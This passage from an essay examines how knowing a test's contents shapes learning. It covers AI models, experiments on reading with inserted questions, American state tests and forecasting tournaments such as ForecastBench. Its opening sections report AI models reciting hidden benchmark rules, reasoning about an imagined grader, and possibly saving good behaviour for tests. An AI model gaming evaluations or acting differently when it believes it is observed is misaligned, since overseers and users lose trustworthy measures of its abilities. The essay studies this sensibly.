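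*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this check and used a language model to judge whether a rule was missing from the instructions. During normal work, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on one. When the auditors got the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the instructions gave none.

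A capable model might guess some rules, such as those about vocal ranges, which music textbooks typically cover. K3's six cases suggest that guesses or the judge's mistakes account for a few of the matches. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule, which guessing does not explain well.

This is a clear case of specialisation that does not transfer, because the model follows the test it remembers rather than the instructions it was given. In another task, on radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro had a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation but decided against it, citing a prohibition that the task did not contain. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. On a real sample with no hidden test, the same imagined rule could have led it to the wrong figure.

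### Models that look for the grader

A model that can recognise a test has some of the informed learner's knowledge, even if nobody tells it what will be scored. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 records of Kimi K3 working on biology tasks and found that it constantly referred to a "grader", even where there was none. The model spent much of its reasoning on what the reference solution might be and what the test's author wanted, which LatchBio had not noticed in any other model. K3's coding scores were close to those of the leading models at the time, but on these biology tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. K3 guessed indiscriminately, and a model that expects a grader everywhere has no reason to behave differently when nobody is scoring it. A model that could reliably tell tests from real use could reserve its effort or good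 behaviour for tests, and keeping the scored questions secret would then give much less protection. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning them, so their written reasoning doesn't fully show how common this is.

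## Human learners told the questions in advance

In 1967 Ernst Rothkopf and E. E. Bisbicos had people read 9,600 words of *The Sea Around Us*, Rachel Carson's book about the oceans, with questions inserted in the text. For one group, the answer to every inserted question was a proper name or a measured quantity. On a later test, this group did much better than the others on new questions about names and quantities. A group whose questions called for technical terms and common words had a similar but weaker advantage. The readers had apparently worked out what kind of fact would be useful and learned more facts of that kind.

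### Where the reading time goes

Reynolds, Standiford and Anderson (1978), in *Distribution of Reading Time When Questions Are Asked About a Restricted Category*, tested directly for this shift in attention. They had 43 students read a revised version of the same text on a computer, four lines at a time. The text had 12 parts, and after each part three of the four groups answered a question. One group's questions always asked for a technical term, another's for a number and the third's for a name. All the students knew that a comprehensive test would follow.

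The table shows the share of test questions that students got right. For students who had inserted questions, each figure is a simple average over the three groups. For the group without inserted questions, it is a simple average over the same kinds of question.

| Test questions | Groups with inserted questions | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated from the text | 40% | 16% |
| New, same kind as the group's inserted questions | 31% | 21% |
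| New, other kinds | 23% | 21% |

The computer also timed each short segment of text. Students with inserted questions spent an average of 13.8 seconds per segment on those containing the kind of fact their questions asked for and 11.9 seconds on those about the other two kinds. Students without questions averaged 12.4 seconds on the same segments. Total reading time was almost the same for both groups, so the students with questions had specialised rather than worked harder.

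On average, this did not harm learning of the other kinds of fact. Students whose questions were about something else got 14% of the new name questions right, compared with 20% for students without questions, but they did about ten points better on technical terms. With about 11 students in each group, either difference could be due to chance. Reynolds and colleagues also warn that the extra time may not have caused the extra learning, because people can slow down at a sentence without doing anything useful with it.

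### Questions before and after a passage

Readers who see a question before a passage know what to look for. If the question comes afterwards, they can't look for its answer as they read, but they can guess what later questions will be like. Rothkopf compared the two in 1966. According to Dowaliby's review in *Adjunct Questions in the Classroom* (1973), readers who met questions after each passage learned more of the material the questions didn't cover than readers without questions. So did a group that saw no questions but was told to read slowly and carefully. To check that the inserted questions didn't give away answers to the test questions on this material, Rothkopf had some people study the inserted questions until they could answer them all. Their scores on the test questions did not improve.

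Ladas objected to Rothkopf's statistics. Rothkopf had seven groups, which can be paired in 21 ways, and testing many pairs separately makes a false positive likely. A stricter analysis of the same data found no significant differences. Dowaliby called the effect weak but reliable and thought Ladas had dismissed it too readily, since six of the seven studies reviewed found a difference in the same direction.

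Hamaker (1986) reviewed the research in *The Effects of Adjunct Questions on Prose Learning* and found that factual questions asked before a passage lowered scores on unrelated test questions. Factual questions asked afterwards also lowered these scores when researchers controlled study time, and raised them only when readers could take as long as they liked. Limited time would explain the difference, because readers with more time can study the questioned facts without neglecting the rest.

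Other ways of marking what matters can have a similar drawback. In a 1964 experiment that Dowaliby describes, underlining and similar cues in the text interfered with learning of the unmarked material.

### A large gain and almost no loss

*Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) provides the most complete evidence on questions asked beforehand. It combines 76 published and unpublished reports covering nearly 8,000 participants. In each study, one group saw questions before a text, video or lecture, and another group studied the same material without them. Effects are in standard deviations of the test scores, so an effect of 0.5 would move an average learner to about the 69th percentile of the group without questions.

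The average effect was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.66) on material that the questions covered and 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.11) on material they did not. Unpublished studies gave similar results, and correcting for possible publication bias lowered the 0.54 average only to 0.45.

Questions can still affect learning of the rest of the material, even though the average effect is 0.04. The studies varied more than chance would explain, and given the variation St. Hilaire and colleagues report, we would expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. They list ten reports of losses on unquestioned material, all from the 1970s, and ten of gains, all from 1992 or later. This may explain why Hamaker's review was more pessimistic. Nobody has established what changed, though the greater use of video in later studies may be part of the reason.

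A real loss on the unquestioned material could be too small to detect. Suppose that questions cover one-twentieth of a text, that learning is proportional to attention, and that readers take all the extra attention for the questioned part evenly from the rest. A gain of 0.54 on the questioned part would then reduce learning of the rest by only about 0.03, which the combined studies could not distinguish from zero. Losses should be easier to detect when questions cover a larger share of the material or when readers have little time.

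The table shows how the effects differed between types of study.

| Type of study | Effect on questioned material | Effect on unquestioned material |
|---|---|---|
| Learners guessed the answers first | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Learners only read the questions | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| All questions came at the start | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Questions came in small batches before each part | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Researchers set the study time | 0.65 | 0.11 |
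| Learners set their own pace | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| The material was video or audio | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| The material was text | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Learners did best on unquestioned material when they could not easily skip it. A reader can scan a page for a keyword, but someone watching a lecture has to sit through everything. Learners who get all the questions at the start may also forget the exact wording and pay attention more broadly, whereas those who get two questions just before a short passage can easily remember them and search for the answers. In the studies where researchers set the reading pace, each additional 50 words a minute lowered the effect on unquestioned material by about 0.2.

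The studies being compared also differ in other ways, and even the favourable conditions produced gains of less than 0.2. Results from real teaching are equally modest. In *The Limited Effects of Prequestions on Learning from Authentic Lecture Videos*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found neither a gain nor a loss on material the questions had not covered. *Investigating the Benefits of Pre-Questions on Lecture-Based Learning*, which tested students in a large lecture course, also found a benefit mainly for material the questions had covered.

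### Reading a question or guessing its answer

The largest difference on questioned material was between learners who had to guess the answers and those who only read the questions. Both groups knew the same questions in advance, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain why the effect was 0.65 with guessing and only 0.22 without. The confidence interval for reading alone (−0.02 to 0.45) just includes zero.

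Most of the 0.54 may therefore come from attempting the questions, even though most attempts are wrong. Trying to answer could make a question easier to remember, or show learners what they don't know and make them curious. *Attentional and Non-attentional Effects of Prequestioning* (Taylor, 1996) describes a consensus that questions work by moving attention away from the rest of the text, and argues that this explanation is incomplete at best. Some eye-tracking studies found that people spend longer on the parts of a text that answer earlier questions, while others found that they spend less time there. St. Hilaire and colleagues complain that researchers have taken both results as support for the attention theory.

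Learners who know the questions in advance still have to find the answers. In experiments that St. Hilaire ran with Shana Carpenter in 2020, people were given questions in advance and took notes while watching a lecture. They benefited from a question only if they had written down the information that answered it. If they hadn't, they did no better on that material than people who had never seen the questions.

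Teachers can also describe a test without revealing any of its questions. *Effects of Questions and Instructions on Learning from Text* (Ellis, Konoske and colleagues, 1983) compared this with giving students practice questions after each section of a text. In the first experiment, 80 students read 1,552 words from *The Sea Around Us*. One group answered a factual practice question after each section, one read instructions about the coming test and how to study for it, one did both, and one did neither. Practice and instructions each raised scores. On questions that neither group had seen, students with only instructions did somewhat better than those with only practice.

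The instructions have to be clear enough to use. In a later experiment, students had to learn to classify call signs, and the first set of instructions did not help. Students' comments showed that many had misunderstood them. Ellis and colleagues then rewrote the instructions, and the new version worked as well as practice questions.

### Broad questions and careful wording

A question about the main idea of a passage can direct readers to more of the text than a question about a detail. Wilhite (1982), in *Pre-passage Questions*, gave 104 students two questions, one broad and one narrow, before each of three texts and told them to read so that they could answer the same questions afterwards. For a text on bird migration, for example, a broad question asked what shortage might force birds to migrate, and a narrow one asked when the first major shortage had occurred. Later, the students unexpectedly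 had to recall everything they could from all three texts.

This study comes close to telling learners which questions will be scored and then testing them, without warning, on the rest of the material. Students remembered more of the material that the questions didn't cover if they had seen a broad question about its topic than if they had seen a narrow question or none. Narrow questions made no overall difference to recall of this material. The extra recall was mostly of main ideas rather than details.

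Each text had three topics, and Wilhite used the topic without a question as the baseline. If the questions drew attention away from that topic, the benefit of broad questions would look larger than it was. St. Hilaire and colleagues excluded studies with this design from their analysis for that reason. In the studies they included, conceptual questions were no better than factual questions for unquestioned material (effects of 0.07 and 0.03). Conceptual questions had a smaller effect on the questioned material, 0.28 compared with 0.58 for factual questions, although that difference could be due to chance.

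How closely the unquestioned material relates to the questions seems to matter more. The average effect was 0.17 on related material and 0.01 on unrelated material. The wording of a question can create such a relation. Before people began reading, Jeri Little and Elizabeth Bjork asked them which of four named geysers in Yellowstone is the tallest. The three wrong options were the right answers to other questions on the later test. People who saw these options did better on those other questions too, but people who answered the same question without options did not.

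The wording of a question can also affect whether seeing it in advance helps people learn its answer. In 1973 Bull and Dizney compared plain questions about a text on education in Bali with versions that pointed out something puzzling, and found that only the puzzling versions improved learning. For example, one plain question asked why the Balinese sent their daughters to train as teachers. The puzzling version added that teachers are usually middle class, and asked why high-caste families did this.

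Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, quote official advice that American teachers ask questions before a lesson to focus attention on what is coming. The experiments support this advice if the questions cover what pupils most need to know, but they give little reason to expect that a few factual questions will improve learning of the whole lesson.

### State tests that repeat themselves

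Much like Rothkopf and Bisbicos's readers, a teacher who has seen several years of a state test does not know the next questions but can easily guess their kind. In 2014 Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak analysed individual questions from the mathematics and English tests of three American states. The tests regularly emphasised some of each state's standards (the skills it expects pupils to learn) and left out others, and a small number of standards typically accounted for a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

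Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had concentrated on what the tests usually covered. Teachers may also have spent more time on those standards because they are central to the subject, which could be why the examiners kept testing them. Since a test doesn't score the standards it leaves out, we can't tell from these data whether pupils learned less of the omitted standards than they would have under a less predictable test.

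Suppose a state has 40 standards, its test always covers the same 20, and pupils have mastered 60% of the material under each. Teachers then shift time to the tested standards, so mastery rises to 75% on those and falls to 50% on the others. The test score goes up by 15 points, but average mastery across all 40 standards rises by only 2.5.

Defenders of predictable tests can reply that some standards are more valuable than others. If each tested standard in this example is worth twice as much as an untested one, the value of what pupils know rises by 6.7 points. If each untested standard is worth twice as much as a tested one, the value falls by 1.7 points. A predictable test can therefore improve education if test writers choose topics for their importance rather than because they are easy to test.

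Test scores alone cannot show which of these happens. Riehl and Welch (2022), in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams*, take no position on whether what pupils learn from test preparation is useful elsewhere. They mention a finding by Raj Chetty and colleagues that teachers differ more in how much they raise mathematics scores than English scores, but that the mathematics gains are less closely related to pupils' later earnings. Some of the mathematics gains may therefore be specific to the tests, though other explanations are possible.

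Riehl and Welch also studied how a test's design affects teachers' incentive to prepare pupils for it, using tests for grades 3 to 8 in six states between 2000 and 2008. In their model, teachers want as many pupils as possible to reach the pass mark, so preparation is most worthwhile if many pupils are close to it and the test measures those pupils precisely. By their preferred measure, this incentive was 22% stronger in mathematics than in English.

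The effects of school policies on test scores were also about 50% larger in mathematics than in English. A 10% stronger relative incentive went with an effect about 8% larger, so incentives would account for roughly a third of the difference. This is only a correlation, and school may matter more for mathematics because children learn much of their English at home. But older studies of class size, many from years when test results had few consequences, found slightly smaller effects in mathematics than in English. That is hard to explain if schools always matter more for mathematics.

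### When the same subject has two tests

Researchers can better tell whether gains carry over by comparing scores on the test that has consequences with scores on one that doesn't. *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (Hout and Elliott, 2011), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, recommends judging incentives by measures outside the incentive system, because people often find ways to raise the measured result without improving what it is supposed to measure.

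From the 1996–97 school year, Chicago required pupils in certain grades to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up, and could put schools with low scores on probation. In a 2005 paper, the economist Brian Jacob compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large Midwestern cities. He found that scores on the city's high-stakes test rose sharply, but that younger pupils' scores did not improve on a state test that had no such consequences.

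Teaching aimed at the high-stakes test could produce this pattern, but there are other explanations:

- Pupils may try harder when the result affects them. A low-stakes test then understates what they know, and part of the difference between the tests reflects effort on the day. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that both effort and skills specific to the test contributed to the gains.
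- Schools may change who takes the test. Jacob found that Chicago schools placed more pupils in special education and held more pupils back a year before the rules required it. Removing weak pupils from the results, or testing pupils who are a year older, can raise a school's average without better teaching.
- Teachers may cheat. Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious patterns of answers in Chicago and estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. If cheating raised scores in 5% of classrooms by a full standard deviation, it would raise the city's average by only 0.05. It would therefore take much more cheating than this to explain a large rise.
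- The two tests may cover different material. Pupils can make real progress on topics that the second test barely includes.

Jacob also found that teachers shifted away from teaching science and social studies, which carried low stakes. This specialisation is between whole subjects, so a second test of mathematics or reading would not detect it.

Riehl and Welch cite four studies, including Jacob's, in which accountability pressure raised high-stakes scores more than low-stakes ones. But low-stakes scores sometimes also rise. Thomas Dee and Jacob estimated that the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that tied consequences for schools to state test results, raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.06. They measured this on a national test that has no consequences for schools or pupils, so preparation for the state tests must have improved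 more than state test scores, at least in mathematics.

### Do weaker pupils gain more?

Lazear's model predicts that weak pupils benefit most from knowing what a test will contain, because they would otherwise study little. Some reading experiments have found a similar pattern. In Wilhite's study, students with larger vocabularies benefited less from broad questions, probably because good readers find the structure of a text without help. That explanation concerns the ability to organise a text, whereas Lazear's concerns the decision whether to study.

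Lazear applies the same reasoning to young children, but the evidence for them looks less favourable. In the studies that St. Hilaire and colleagues combined, the average effect on material the questions covered was 0.22 for schoolchildren and 0.62 for adults. Only 20 of the results came from children, and these varied widely. None of these studies compared announced with hidden questions at fixed stakes, so they test his prediction only indirectly.

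Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found that after both Chicago's 1996 reforms and No Child Left Behind, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A pass mark gives teachers a reason to concentrate on pupils who are close to it, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Lazear. The weakest pupils might have benefited from knowing what to study, but they may have missed out because a realistic improvement would not have raised them to the pass mark.

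The reforms also changed the stakes, and in Lazear's model higher stakes make pupils study more whether or not they know the questions. Neither the Chicago studies nor the comparisons of state tests compared pupils who knew an exam's topics with pupils who took the same exam without knowing them, so this research leaves Lazear's prediction about weak pupils largely untested.

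## Forecasting tournaments

Entrants in a forecasting tournament can read the questions before they prepare their answers, whereas teachers can only guess what will be on the next state test. The organiser publishes each question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Entrants research the question, give a probability and revise it as news comes in. When the question closes, the organiser resolves it by applying the rule to what happened, then scores the forecasts.

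Entrants rarely see all the questions at the start of a tournament. The forecasting website Metaculus, for example, releases new questions each week during its Metaculus Cup. An entrant can research the open questions one at a time, or build up general knowledge that will also help with later ones.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament between five university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers in its first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when 199 questions closed. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. IARPA chose the questions, which stayed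 open for about 100 days on average.

The project used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this is twice the score used in earlier sections and runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The project averaged each forecaster's score over the days a question was open, then over questions.

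Volunteers could answer whichever questions they liked. Those who answered at least 25 received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards gave them a reason to be accurate. If they skipped a question, the project gave them the average score of the others in their experimental group, so it was worth answering only if they expected to beat that average.

Most people answered far more questions than the minimum. The average was 48 in the first year and 65 in the second. The project named the top 2% of the first year's forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. In the second year they answered 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, so they did not get their results by concentrating on a few questions. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6.

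Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both years. Those who updated their forecasts more often had better scores (a correlation of 0.49), as did those who spent longer on a question before forecasting (0.30). The number of questions they answered had almost no relation to accuracy. Updating helps partly because later forecasts can use later news, and its effect disappeared when the researchers counted only first forecasts. People who enjoy politics may also update more and know more to begin with.

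### How skipping changes a ranking

Suppose a tournament has two easy questions, on events with a 95% chance of happening, and two hard ones, on events with a 60% chance. A large crowd forecasts 80% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. Four people enter:

- Ada gives the exact chance on all four questions.
- Dev gives the exact chance on the easy questions and skips the hard ones.
- Ben forecasts 85% on the easy questions and skips the hard ones.
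- Cleo gives the exact chance on the hard questions and skips the easy ones.

The table shows their expected scores under four scoring methods, with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. Lower is better in the first two score columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Entrant | Average Brier score on answers | Average with the crowd's score for skipped questions | Total peer score | Difficulty-adjusted index |
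|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.144 | 0.144 | 22.8 | 62.1 |
| Dev | 0.048 | 0.149 | 18.8 | 62.9 |
| Ben | 0.058 | 0.154 | 8.6 | 61.6 |
| Cleo | 0.240 | 0.155 | 4.0 | 61.3 |

A plain average puts Ben well ahead of Ada, although her forecasts on the easy questions are better than his. Cleo's forecasts are perfect, but she comes last because she answered only hard questions. Filling in the crowd's score, as the Good Judgment Project did, puts Ada first. For their own analysis, Mellers and colleagues left out the filled-in scores and compared each forecaster with everyone else who had answered the same question.

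Metaculus's peer score also compares forecasters on the same question. It is

100 × ln(own probability ÷ others' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred and the second is a geometric average over the other forecasters. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened, when the others gave 60%, earns 29 points. A tournament ranking adds up these scores and counts a skipped question as zero. Skipping an easy question then brings no penalty and no advantage, except that the forecaster gives up any lead they would have had on it.

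The last column follows ForecastBench, a benchmark on which the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), its adjusted score for each question is

Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The table measures difficulty by the crowd's expected score. The index is 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score), so without adjustment a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50.

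This adjustment puts Ben and Cleo behind Ada, but Dev is now ahead of her with the same forecasts. Ada's lead over the crowd is smaller on the hard questions, so answering them lowers her average. Adjusting for difficulty therefore doesn't remove the advantage of answering only the questions where one's lead is largest. That matters less on ForecastBench, which poses about 500 questions together every two weeks. There, the adjustment is needed mostly to compare entrants from different rounds.

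Which questions a forecaster chooses to answer may reveal something about their skill. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out that ordinary scores don't account for this choice, and study whether good and bad forecasters choose differently.

### When the outcome decides how much a forecast counts

The Good Judgment Project closed a question as soon as the event happened, and averaged scores over the days it had been open. An early forecast therefore counted for more if the event happened than if it didn't, which gave forecasters a reason to overstate the event's probability early on. Comparing forecasters on the same questions doesn't remove this incentive.

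Take a question that is open for at most two days, with a 20% chance on each day that the event happens if it hasn't already. The chance that it happens at all is 36%. If it happens on the first day, that day's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up half. The three possibilities have these weights:

- The event happens on the first day: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20.
- The event happens on the second day: 0.16 × ½ = 0.08.
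- The event doesn't happen: 0.64 × ½ = 0.32.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting (0.20 + 0.08) ÷ 0.60, or about 47%, on the first day, although the honest forecast is 36%. An organiser can remove this incentive to misreport by carrying the last forecast forward and scoring the days after an early resolution too.

In public debate, people often select by outcome more crudely, judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma*, by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, warns that this can discredit skilled forecasters. If each of many possible crises has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% every time is exactly right, and one who says 90% is badly wrong. But if they are judged only on the crises that occurred, the first has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.01, where lower is better.

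### A single prize for the best score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters want the best expected score, but many tournaments reward only those who finish at the top. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate by moving their reports towards 0 or 1.

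*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

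Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A forecaster who is already ahead may prefer caution, because copying their closest rival's remaining forecasts stops that rival from catching up. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) examines how far contests of this kind depart from honesty, and notes that awarding the win to the highest total score is still the most popular method.

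Witkowski and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for picking a winner can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. A fixed rule has only as many possible results as there are entrants, while each entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

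where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. An entrant can't change the others' scores, so the way to maximise the chance of winning is to maximise their own expected score, which requires honesty. In the example above, honesty gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance of winning by her own estimate, while reporting 95% lowers it to 49.4%.

The lottery still gives entrants a reason to forecast honestly across several events if the organiser draws one event at random and runs the lottery on that event alone, which is a form of hidden scoring. But the lottery then picks the best forecaster only slightly more often than the others. With 100 entrants, nobody can have more than a 2% chance of winning.

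To do better, Witkowski and colleagues propose a separate lottery for every event, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries. This rewards honesty if forecasters think the events are unrelated, and the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as events are added, though sometimes very slowly. Suppose 199 unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one entrant always says 80% while the other always says 90%. If both submit those forecasts whatever the prize rule, the better forecaster wins about 97% of the time when the prize goes to the higher total score. With the lotteries, the better forecaster wins about 56% of the time, and it would take more than 30,000 events to match that 97%.

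Exaggeration also does less harm if the organiser only wants the crowd's average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than an average of honest ones. They add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

### Skill across subjects and horizons

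Mellers and colleagues found that good forecasters stayed good. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores still differed by more than half a standard deviation. The superforecasters also kept their lead in the second year, though by then they were working in elite teams, which may have helped them.

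When the researchers sorted the questions by region, length and format, people who did well on one kind also tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) adds that accurate forecasters tend to excel at other quantitative and logical tasks. But every group of questions in the researchers' comparison counted towards the score, so forecasters had a reason to work on all of them. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done on subjects they knew nobody would score.

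Accuracy depends heavily on how long it will be until the answer is known. The table gives average second-year scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions open for at least a month. Always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
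| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as untrained people working alone did in the last. But none of the project's questions stayed open for much more than a year, so these results provide little evidence about forecasts for the coming decades.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study that covers more subjects, with about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms and horizons from hours to years. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good average accuracy can therefore hide errors on the subjects that matter most.

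### Questions that resolve in time

Organisers need answers before they can award prizes, so they favour questions that resolve soon. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that questions in IARPA's tournament generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%. Organisers can use such questions to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones quickly, but the questions leave out rare disasters and slow changes.

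Critics complain that short-term questions displace more important ones. Even a short-term question often has to be about something easier to check than what people care about, such as confirmed cases of a disease instead of actual infections. Forecasters then have a reason to study how much testing a country does, which helps them predict confirmed cases but tells them little about how many people are infected.

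Adding questions about rare disasters to an ordinary tournament would change little, because the Brier score barely rewards accuracy on them. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event with a 0.1% chance overstates the risk tenfold, but expects to lose only about 0.00008 points. A forecaster who says 50% when the true chance is 60% expects to lose 0.01 points, more than 100 times as much. An entrant with limited time can therefore expect to gain more by working on the second question, even if the first is about a nuclear war.

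In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of catastrophes up to the year 2100, along with many nearer events. Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts, so the institute also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say. Scoring these predictions can reward careful thought, but it tests whether people know one another's opinions, which may all be wrong.

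In 2025 the institute published a follow-up on the short-term questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Experts had put the risk of human extinction much higher than superforecasters had, but participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk, so three years of results did little to show which group was right.

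### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

AI systems now take part in many of these tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024) began with 17 language models. According to Epoch AI, its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while a program generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

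Parity seems to have come slightly sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. At about the same time, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* still placed the superforecasters' median forecast first, with an overall index of 69.3. On market questions alone, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters. Four months earlier, the superforecasters had led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

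Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament and sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with AI forecasts on different questions. The difficulty adjustment is meant to make the scores comparable, but the institute agrees that it becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that because several AI systems enter every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

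Results on new questions also suggest a close contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to distinguish from chance, whereas they had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals individually still beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that entered an AI agent in the Metaculus Cup, reported in August 2026 that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that tournament.

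### Copying the market

Entrants on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question. An entrant could submit that price as its forecast and do as well as the market without knowing anything about the subject. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), compared the 527 forecasters tested by August with this strategy. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

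A high rank on questions that have a market price may reflect knowing when to submit that price unchanged. This is useful, but it doesn't carry over to questions without a market. Failing to beat the price doesn't prove a lack of skill either, since a busy market combines the knowledge of many people, and a skilled forecaster working alone might reach much the same probability. The organiser could test forecasters' own skill by withholding the price from some entrants.

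*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting but would probably improve gradually.

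Causal questions are even harder to score. A bad economy might both help a party win and cause a crash, so a correct conditional forecast wouldn't show whether the party's victory made the crash more likely. The institute is testing AI systems on a computer game, *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. It is also an open question whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to real economies.

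Both people and machines seem to be poor at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, that year.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can train a model to forecast by giving it questions that have resolved and using a proper score as the reward. The model must not have seen the answers, so the questions have to be newer than its other training data. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how older benchmarks with fixed questions became unreliable because models may have seen the answers, which led researchers to keep adding new questions.

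The reward is also noisy, because each question resolves only once. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% scores higher than an honest forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, so the model needs many questions to learn that honest forecasts score higher on average.

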